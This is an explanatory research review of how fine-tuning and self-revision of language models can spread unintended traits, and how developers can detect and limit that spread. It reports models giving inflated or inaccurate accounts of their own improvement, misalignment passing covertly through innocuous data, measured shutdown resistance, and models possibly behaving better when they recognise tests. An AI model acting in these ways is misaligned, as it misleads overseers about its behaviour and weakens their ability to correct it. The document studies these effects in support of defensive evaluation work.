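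When a model revises itself, the same calculation could cover traits nobody meant to change. A developer could score the leaflet candidates for brusqueness as well as plainness, and check before training whether the judge tends to keep the brusque ones. As with the Price equation, though, this works only for traits visible in the answers, so it can't predict a change in how the model responds to shutdown.

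The experiment followed only two small models through short loops, and it measured only risk preference and the models' descriptions of their own coding habits. Most of the remaining forecast error arose because agreement changed during a run, as training altered the answers that the judge had to compare. For this reason, some runs that differed only in their random seed moved in opposite directions. The researcher measured only the value the loop was selecting on, so the results don't show how far the change spread.

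### Agents that edit their own instructions

In two studies from November 2026, models revised themselves more freely, by editing text they read before each task. Stroganov gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for drafting, testing and adopting new versions of it. Each model did three runs with no goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to make itself better, for a total of 54.

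The models differed most in whether they stopped revising. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs, and in another it was still revising at version 101. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected less than 4%.

The models' written values were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of every model's runs, and no model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, power-seeking or harm. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the wording for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) disappeared between versions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A value missing from the prompt may still guide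 behaviour, because the model's training hasn't changed.

The models' assessments of their own progress were unreliable. Stroganov took test questions from the runs aimed at improvement and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model then chose between the answers without being told which prompt had produced each. GPT-4o could not reliably tell them apart in any of 20 comparisons, although it had described the changes as major advances. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from its old prompt eight times and the one from its new prompt three times. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, the models never mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

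The other study, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve a program over 15 sessions. On a programming-contest problem, agents whose values favoured bold changes had the highest average score, about 572,000, and those whose values favoured caution had the lowest, about 512,000. When the agents could also edit their values, the bold group's average fell to about 557,000 and the cautious group's rose to about 537,000. Agents that start with opposite values may become more alike as they revise them, even if nobody intends it. It isn't clear that this improves results, since the best group's average fell.

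Both studies changed text without changing the models' weights. They show what models choose to write about themselves and how well the models judge the result. Neither study tests whether training on a self-revision causes spillover.

### Traits that no reader can see

Training on a model's own answers can pass on more than their explicit content. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through data that has no apparent connection to the trait. The owl experiment by Tan and colleagues was an example.

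*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure for subliminal learning. A system prompt tells the teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and a filter keeps only those made up of three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student model on 10,000 of these sequences without the system prompt, then ask it for its favourite animal. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), misalignment can pass between models this way too, even after researchers filter out every meaningful trace of it.

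Self-revision uses almost the same setup. The leaflet assistant writes its new answers while reading a principle about respect, and then its developer trains the same model on those answers without the principle. If the principle also makes the assistant impatient with rules, training could pass some of that impatience into the weights, even if the answers state every dose correctly. Attitudes that the developer wants might pass into the weights the same way.

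Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model, as they are in self-revision. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it was more likely than any control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

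| What the teacher and student shared | Students affected | Median rise among those affected (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the effect of shared weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports their proof that if a student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher, as measured by the loss function used to train the teacher. This applies even when the data is about numbers and the loss concerns animals.

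The signal is sometimes simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared first in the teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences transmitted 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. A statistical check might therefore catch part of the signal in some models, but a reviewer who reads the answers one by one would not.

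Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on low-rank adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model while training all the weights, so avoiding adapters does not reliably prevent it.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's particular trait. A hidden signal could therefore also cause spillover.

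A model's traits can be hard to detect in its behaviour. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that learned from numbers its predecessor generated. The final models in three such chains still named the owl in 21.1% of their answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the models named it in none of 180 answers, yet their activations were shifted in the owl-loving teacher's direction on every test prompt. Adding the shift from one of these models to the original Qwen model's activations made the original model name owls even without the system prompt.

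Most of this evidence comes from deliberately strong preferences for animals. A principle about respecting adults is milder than an instruction to think about cats all the time, and 500 answers are far fewer than 10,000 sequences. Nobody knows how much of a mild attitude would carry over in the leaflet training. Some of it could carry over even if a reader finds no trace of it in the answers, and this is most likely when the model that writes the answers shares weights with the model trained on them, as it does in self-revision.

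### Can a model foresee or notice its own spillover?

If the assistant could predict the side effects of its own fine-tuning, it could warn its developer before training began. Hunter and colleagues asked their three models whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or leave unchanged each of the others. The models reasoned freely before answering, and in some versions of the test they could read five of the training examples. They predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time. At that rate, a model that considered 23 other traits would get about nine of them wrong.

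The forecasts also predicted the size of the changes poorly. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between the predicted direction and the measured spillover was only 0.23. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting for the same models, was right about the direction 64% of the time. The models therefore showed no sign of predicting the effects of their own training better than an outside model could.

Models struggle even to describe how they behave now. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would misbehave in different situations, then compared their predictions with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. The correlation was 0.04 when the model had only a description of the situations and 0.24 when it could read the exact test questions, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general"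 gave 0.28.

The models also rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer and larger models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

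Large changes are easier for a model to report. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code until they became broadly misaligned. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage. At each stage, the models rated themselves on qualities such as honesty and harmfulness, without seeing any examples of their own behaviour. On a scale where 1 is worst, the average rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 model versions, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with measured harmfulness.

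These results are compatible with the failures Blandfort and Pawar found. A model may be able to tell that it has become much more harmful without knowing in which situations it behaves harmfully. Spillover from a well-meant revision is likely to be smaller and more specific, and therefore harder to notice.

A model can also report improvement before its behavior has improved enough. After the repair, the models trained on trivia rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on average, but their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, and the harmfulness measure was strict because it used the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a developer who relied on the self-reports would have stopped the repair too soon. Self-reports from an assistant that revised itself might be misleading in the same way.

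### How small changes add up

A side effect too small to matter after one revision may matter after ten. Suppose each revision shifts some unrelated trait by 0.1 standard deviations. If every shift is in the same direction, the total after ten revisions is 1.0 standard deviation. If the directions are random and independent, the shifts partly cancel and the typical total is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32.

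Drift makes the larger figure more plausible, because different fine-tuning runs tend to push the same model in the same direction. But drift may not continue at the same rate. If it works mainly by undoing post-training, it should slow as the model approaches its pretrained state.

The locality condition has the same weakness if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. Ten revisions that each stay within a tolerance ε can move the model by as much as 10ε. If each revision may change how often the model resists shutdown by up to two percentage points, the model could pass ten reviews in a row and end up with a resistance rate 20 points higher.

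Experiments with repeated training suggest that traits don't usually build up across generations. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or misanthropy, and then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, every generation began as a fresh copy of the original model. The traits mostly held steady or faded. With free-form documents as training data, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth usually made the writing less coherent, and one model trained to be superstitiously optimistic ended up producing little except lucky emojis.

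Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation in repeated rounds. This method trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each round, the favoured answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, when each round built on the previous round's weights. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. An assistant that keeps revising its latest version is closer to the setup that builds on previous weights, and so is more exposed to this growth.

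Restarting doesn't remove everything, because the training data can carry a trait forward. In the chains that Vo and colleagues trained, the share of answers naming the owl fell from 100% in the teacher to 55.6% after one step, and each later generation kept roughly 90% of the previous one's rate. If a self-revision loop kept 90% of its earlier side effects and added a new shift of 0.1 each round, the total would reach about 0.65 after ten rounds and eventually level off at 1.0.

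That calculation combines results from different settings, so it is only an illustration. Both teams implanted a trait once and watched what happened to it. In a series of self-revisions, each revision would have a new reason and new training data, and could have its own side effects.

### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody appears to have tested the locality of a self-revision directly. In such a test, a model would criticise its own behaviour and record its reason, and people would decide before training which behaviour that reason covers. The developer would then train the model's weights on its rewritten answers and measure behaviour inside and outside that scope. The July 2026 loop changed weights without recorded reasons or a defined scope, while the agents that edited their own instructions often gave reasons but kept the same weights. Estimates of how far a self-revision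 would spread therefore rest on experiments that each lack at least one of these steps.

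## How can spillover from one revision be detected?

A developer could run the missing experiment with methods that already exist. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, offers the closest template. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice, measured how their behaviour changed, and worked out how small a change the tests could have caught. Adapted to the locality test, the procedure has five steps:

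1. Write down the reason for the revision, and have people other than the model label each test prompt as inside or outside its scope before training starts.
2. Cover the training domain, the rest of the scope and the behaviour outside it, with some of the outside prompts written in the style of the training data.
3. Put the same prompts to the original model, the revised model, a matched control and a neutral fine-tune.
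4. Compare the four versions on each behaviour separately.
5. Check that the revised model still writes coherent answers and has kept its abilities.

For the leaflet revision, the written reason might be that an adult who asks for a fact in a public document should get it plainly, unless something in the conversation gives a reason not to. The most useful prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether this reason applies. For example, an adult and a twelve-year-old can ask about the same painkiller in the same words, or a user can ask for a court's fee and then for a judge's home address.

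Kaplan's rules for writing questions also help with the distant prompts. If the right answer depends on who has authority, the setting has to make clear who does, so an order to shut down should come from the operator's system prompt and not from a user who claims to be in charge. A question in a chat should ask what the model would do, not tell it to do something it has no tools for. The original model also shouldn't score close to 0% or 100%, because the score could then barely move any further in that direction.

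Questions written to detect spillover are often recognisable as test questions. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions at about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Behaviour had changed just as much on the most test-like questions as on the others, but if a model recognised a test and behaved better during it, the test would miss the spillover. Some of the prompts should therefore come from real users.

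### What the controls explain

With invented figures, the results for the leaflet revision might look like this.

| Behaviour | Original | Neutral fine-tune | Matched control | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a court's published fee plainly | 20% | 21% | 20% | 85% |
| Helps a user track down a former partner | 2% | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Resists shutdown | 3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The first row shows that the change reached the rest of its scope. In the second, unwanted help rose by nine points. Three of those points also appear in the neutral fine-tune, so they are probably drift. The matched control adds one more, which comes from training on questions about medicines. If we assume that the effects add up, the remaining five come from the plain answers. In the third row, the whole rise is drift.

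All nine points in the second row and all three in the third still count as spillover. The subtraction only helps the developer identify what to fix. Better answers might remove the five points, but probably not the drift.

Comparing a fine-tuned model only with a fine-tuned control can hide changes in the control. Kaplan measured the effect of training on harmful medical advice against a copy of the model trained on correct advice about the same questions, but that copy had changed too. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first, the copy trained on correct advice refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model did. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the drop was 19 points. The difference between the harmful-advice and correct-advice copies would not have revealed these drops. The figures are rough because Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and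 the set of harmful requests was small.

For the matched control for the leaflet revision, it would be better to have the assistant reword its 500 original, hedged answers about as heavily as it rewrote the plain ones, but keep the hedges, and then train a copy on the result. The assistant already gives answers like the originals, so training on them unchanged would barely change its weights, and the control would show less drift than the revision causes.

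An average can hide a large change in one behaviour, so it helps to report each behaviour separately. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that harmful training lowered the overall rate of good answers by only 2.6 points, which could easily have been chance. Over the same questions, the model became about 18 points less likely to decline resources or access that its task didn't need.

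### How many questions are enough?

Suppose reviewers put 300 different requests for help with stalking to the revised assistant, and it refuses them all. If its true rate of helping is p, the chance of seeing no bad answer in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the limit is 1.0%, so the result rules out a rate much above 1% but is compatible with a rate of 0.5%.

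Suppose the reviewers test 24 behaviours with 300 questions each and see no bad answers. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 24 is too low could be as high as 71%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 24. Using 0.0021 instead of 0.05 in the formula raises the limit for each behaviour to 2.0%. To get it back to 1%, the reviewers would need about 615 questions per behaviour, or nearly 15,000 in total.

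Most behaviours don't start at zero, so reviewers have to compare two rates, which takes more questions. Kaplan calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each model. By the same method, detecting a rise in resistance to shutdown from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 answers from each version. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing them question by question can reduce these numbers, because it cancels out differences in how provocative the questions are.

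Kaplan recommends reporting the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions, each asked in six wordings, that change was about 3 points for a model that gave the good answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more varied answers. Detecting a 5-point change in those models would have taken 50 to 140 questions. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge model would hardly help, because the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

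When a test finds no change, the report should give the range of changes that the data still allow. "No change in willingness to accept shutdown" could mean that the reviewers ruled out any change above one point, or that they asked only 20 questions and could have missed a 15-point change.

### Repeated answers and repeated training

The formula for the upper limit assumes 300 independent samples. Reviewers often write 30 questions and collect ten answers to each, which also gives 300 answers but much less information. If the assistant refuses a request once, it will probably refuse the same request the next nine times. In the extreme case, each question draws either ten bad answers or none, so there are only 30 independent samples. Putting n = 30 into the formula gives a limit of about 10% instead of 1%. For a set of eight questions, such as the standard set in studies of emergent misalignment,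 the limit would be 31%, however many answers the researchers collected.

Real cases fall somewhere in between. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between answers to different wordings of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites a finding by Miller (2024) that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers usually report. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error takes nine times as much data. The remedy is to write more questions and to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single answers.

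Training is also random, since two runs on the same 500 answers can start from different adapter weights and take the answers in a different order. These differences had little effect in Kaplan's repeated runs, but some of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained twice became misaligned in only one of the two runs. If a revision caused spillover in half of all runs, a single run would show no spillover half the time, but five runs would all show none only about 3% of the time.

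Extra training runs show whether a difference between the revision and its control comes from the answers or from chance, and whether the developer can expect the same result after training again. The controls need repeating for the same reason. The developer still needs to test the exact weights it plans to release, since those are what people will use.

### With and without reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kaplan found that doing so can hide most of a change caused by fine-tuning. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice. The table shows how much less often each copy declined resources or access it didn't need, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

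| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a reviewer would have passed the copy trained on 75% harmful answers. It gave harmful advice on only 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned first, compared with 42% when reasoning was off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, were enough to hide most of the change in this copy.

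The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so it didn't conceal bad intentions. Kaplan suggests, as one explanation, that the training answers contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. If so, the leaflet revision runs the same risk, because its 500 answers don't include reasoning either. The finding comes from a single small reasoning model, but testing with reasoning on and off is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and many businesses shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

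### Damage that looks like a change in values

Fine-tuning can make a model less capable, and a judge may mistake the result for a change in its values. If the revised assistant loses track of long conversations, it may give dosage information to someone who mentioned planning an overdose 20 messages earlier. That is dangerous, but it needs a different remedy than it would if the assistant had come to value caution less.

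Reviewers can separate the two by scoring coherence separately from each behaviour and running standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, as Domingues and colleagues did in EMERGE. They should also report how many answers they discarded. In Kaplan's main test, the original Qwen model almost never ran out of space before answering, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. A study that dropped such cases without reporting them would be comparing nearly all of the original model's answers with only some of the trained copy's.

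The judge makes mistakes, but it makes many of the same ones about both versions, so they largely cancel in the comparison. The judge can therefore be less capable than the model it scores. The same judge has to score both versions with the same instructions, and it will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots.

### Comparing two versions automatically

Every test so far checks for something a reviewer thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to search for differences without a list of what to look for. In the simpler method, both versions of the model answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model notes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar notes, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives shorter answers".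 A judge then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

The method worked well on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. It revealed that the new version gave harmful or unethical advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs, but it identified the right model every time it appeared. The method also showed that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68, which nobody had intended. It revealed undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as well. For instance, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

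The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. It detected two real side effects, shorter answers and more factual errors, but missed the assumption itself because the model never expressed it in its answers to the prompts used.

The same difficulty would arise with the leaflet revision. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone trying to track down a former partner, a random sample of 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Automatic comparison is therefore best at finding common changes that nobody expected, and reviewers still have to write prompts to test for rare, dangerous ones. They can also run the comparison on those prompts alone, which might reveal changes that the scoring rules don't cover.

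*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes generating hypotheses in a different way, by having models explain changes that their fine-tuning didn't target. Models are poor at describing their own behaviour, so reviewers should check these explanations before relying on them.

### Reading the change inside the model

A developer with access to the weights can also look for changes that haven't appeared in any answer. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. They averaged the differences between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered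 unrelated prompts. With the difference added, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes responded to a request for a joke with text that resembled a baking manual.

To measure how informative this was, the researchers gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. GPT-5 identified the broad subject or aim for 91% of the models with five questions to each. Without the activation differences, it identified only 39%, even with 50 questions.

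The method mostly reveals what the training data was about. Reviewers of the leaflet revision already know that, so they would ignore words about tablets and doses and look for words that don't belong, such as words of scorn or impatience. A faint trace is not evidence that a revision stayed local, because traces can be weak for other reasons. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, GPT-5 mostly failed to identify the subject, and broad training in how to chat left little or no trace.

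*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned versions of a model give to every possible next token. Over many passages of ordinary text, it counts how often the fine-tuned version favours each token more than the original does. This method needs no access to activations, and it found more relevant words than activation differences did at every level of training-data dilution. On models with deliberately planted biases, a single search found words related to only just over a third of the biases.

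If a revision also changes the model's architecture, these subtractions no longer work, because the two models' activations don't correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses that case by learning a single set of features for both models and looking for those that only one of them has.

### Persona vectors as detectors

Persona vectors can be used to check for particular changes, whereas the methods above check for any change. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that separates answers showing a trait from answers that don't. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) use these vectors to monitor, predict and reduce persona changes during fine-tuning. Developers can also use them to screen training data. For the leaflet revision,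 a developer could find the direction for "dismissive", measure how far each of the 500 rewritten answers moved along it from the original, and set aside those that moved furthest.

Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they instructed the model to show it and then to do the opposite, and used the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they used 115 neutral prompts to measure how far the model had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tunes then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

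The test used 468 saved copies of four models, 217 of which gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The seven readings together missed four of the 217 and raised five false alarms. A single persona vector for "evil" missed eight and raised 64 false alarms, more than a quarter of the other 251 copies. The pattern across several traits is therefore more informative than a single direction.

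Harmless training also moves the readings. Training Llama on safe answers to questions about extreme sports moved its readings 72% as far as training on dangerous answers did, though the model gave almost no misaligned answers. Kaplan found an even stronger effect with the same monitoring code. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as harmful content then added, but did not make its behaviour any worse. Reviewers therefore can't conclude much from a revised assistant's reading until they compare it with readings from the controls.

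The monitor has two other limits that matter for self-revision. First, it learns from examples of models that went wrong. Without any of the harmful-advice datasets or the extreme-sports data among those examples, it missed 68% of the misaligned copies. Nobody has a comparable collection of well-meant revisions that spilled over. Second, it failed on models that were already misaligned when the fine-tuning began, and refitting it didn't restore its accuracy. An assistant that has revised itself several times may already differ from the model it was when its developer set up the monitor.

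Cruder signals are even less reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the similarity between adapters and the size of the weight updates changed inconsistently during training and didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

### Tracing a bad answer back to the training data

If the tests find spillover, comparing gradients can help the developer find which of the 500 answers caused it. A gradient is the change that training on one example would make to the weights. If a leaflet answer and a harmful reply have similar gradients, training on the first should make the second more likely, even if the two texts look unrelated.

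Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, studied models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They took harmful replies from each model and scored 12,000 code examples, half of them insecure, by how closely the examples' gradients matched those of the replies. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50% in either case.

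In the same models before the harmful training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, close to chance. The link therefore became visible only after that training, so here the method could help explain spillover but not predict it. Results from one model also didn't always carry over to another. When the researchers used the Qwen model to compare the code with Mistral's harmful replies, the figure fell to 24.7%, worse than guessing.

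A broader use of gradients did work before training. The same researchers scored the 939,343 training examples of Tülu 3 by their similarity to unsafe replies and removed the top 20%. Three small models trained on the rest were easier to protect against an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, and by seven or eight percentage points for the other two. But the researchers tested only general safety and didn't try to trace specific behaviours such as sycophancy, which a locality test would need.

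Finding the influential examples may not be enough to fix the problem. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked their estimates of influence by removing examples and retraining, 12 times for each selection. A model trained on the full set of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate only to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set.

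The most influential examples also differed from model to model, so a developer can't identify them once and reuse the list. If the same is true of the leaflet answers, deleting the worst 100 will reduce the spillover but not eliminate it, because the other 400 train the model toward much the same behavior.

### Behaviours nobody tested, cases nobody agrees on

Tests cover only the behaviours someone thought to include. The automatic methods can find other changes, but only if those changes show up in the prompts the methods use or leave a readable trace. Reviewers can therefore say that a revision caused no change above a stated size in the behaviours they tested, but not that it caused no spillover. Even the first claim holds only for the conditions they tried, since some changes appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

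Reviewers also can't settle a disagreement about a revision's scope by measuring its effects better. Suppose the revised assistant has become more willing to answer a self-described nurse who asks about overdoses. Reviewers can measure that change accurately and still disagree about whether the reason for the revision supports the change.

Disputed prompts like this one need a third category, alongside "inside" and "outside", that doesn't count toward the verdict. For example, seven people could label every prompt independently, and any prompt on which fewer than six agree would count as disputed. The reviewers would keep each person's label and explanation, and report separately how the model's behaviour changed on the disputed prompts.

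They can then check whether the dispute changes the result. Suppose behaviour changed by an average of one point on 200 prompts outside the scope, and by 30 points on 50 disputed ones. Spillover averages one point if the disputed prompts all belong inside the scope, and (200 × 1 + 50 × 30) / 250 = 6.8 points if they all belong outside. With a tolerance of two points, the revision passes in the first case and fails in the second, and collecting more answers won't change that. The developer has to decide what the reason covers, or retrain with examples that preserve the assistant's original behaviour in the disputed cases.

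Kaplan used a similar check for replies that took no clear position, which human and AI reviewers had classified differently. Excluding those replies left the main findings intact but removed three marginal ones. If a third of the prompts in a locality test fall into the disputed category, the written reason is too vague, and the developer should rewrite it before training anything.

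## How can spillover be bounded, and what does that cost?

A developer can limit spillover during training by adding a penalty or extra data to hold the model close to its old behaviour. After training, the developer can use a rule written in advance to decide whether to keep the new version. Both are necessary, because a training method that usually limits spillover may still fail on a particular run, and rejecting a bad version doesn't produce a better one.

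### A penalty for moving away from the old model

The most direct training method penalises changes to answers outside the scope. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the old policy π₀ and the new policy π₁, the divergence on a prompt x is:

KL(x) = Σ π₁(y | x) ln(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero if the two policies match, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for the leaflet revision would become:

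loss = loss on the 500 rewritten answers + λ × average KL(x) over prompts outside the scope

A larger λ puts more weight on preserving the model's behavior on the outside prompts. Nobody has to write answers for those prompts, because training compares the new model's probabilities with the old model's. A developer who is training a low-rank adapter can get the old model's probabilities by switching the adapter off.

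Pinsker's inequality uses the divergence to limit how much behaviour can change, because the total variation distance is at most √(KL / 2). Suppose the divergence on a request for help finding a former partner is 0.02 nats (the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms). The distance is then at most √0.01 = 0.1, so no kind of response to that request, including kinds nobody thought to score, can become more than 10 percentage points more or less likely.

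Ten points is a loose limit for a rare and serious behaviour. If the old model helped with that request 2% of the time, a direct calculation from the same 0.02 nats gives a tighter limit. The new model could help at most about 5.4% of the time, which is still nearly three times the old rate. To guarantee through Pinsker's inequality that the rate changes by no more than two points, the developer would have to keep the divergence to at most 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 nats.

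All these figures are for whole responses. A response's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each of its tokens, so a developer who looks at the average per token can badly misjudge the limit. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, which is too high for the inequality to give any limit.

The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence, so a penalty measured on recipes and jokes may do nothing to stop the assistant from answering "What is the home address of X?" Even on the measured prompts, an average can hide a large change. If 99 prompts show no divergence and one shows 2 nats, the average is 0.02 nats. Behaviour across the 100 prompts changes by at most ten percentage points on average, but on that one prompt a 2% chance of helping a stalker could rise to about 67%. Since the penalty only discourages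 change, the developer still has to measure the divergence after training, on prompts not used in the penalty.

### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several ways to stop a narrow lesson from spreading. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using one defence at a time. In these tests the bad advice is the intended lesson, so a good defence lets the model learn it but keeps it out of answers to general questions. The table averages their results over the four datasets.

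| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering towards an "evil" persona during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Mixing in random ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
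| Mixing in selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty nearly stopped the spread, but the model also learned only about half as much of the lesson. One reason is that Kaczér and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training examples themselves, so it directly limited what the model could learn from them. The penalty reduced learning most when the lesson differed sharply from what the model already knew. When the model had to learn arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, it reached 30% to 38% correct with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm.

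A penalty on outside prompts still lets the leaflet answers change, so it should avoid most of this drawback, although these experiments didn't test it. The penalty would also have to stay in place during later revisions. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

Mixing in ordinary data means adding examples of good answers on other subjects. Each example shows the model one good answer, whereas the KL penalty preserves the old probabilities of all answers to a prompt. Mixing in randomly chosen examples did less to stop the spread, but it didn't interfere with the lesson. Mixing worked better when the researchers trained several deliberately misaligned models and chose examples to which those models gave a much lower probability than the original model did. They left out refusals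 because including them had made the model's general answers less coherent.

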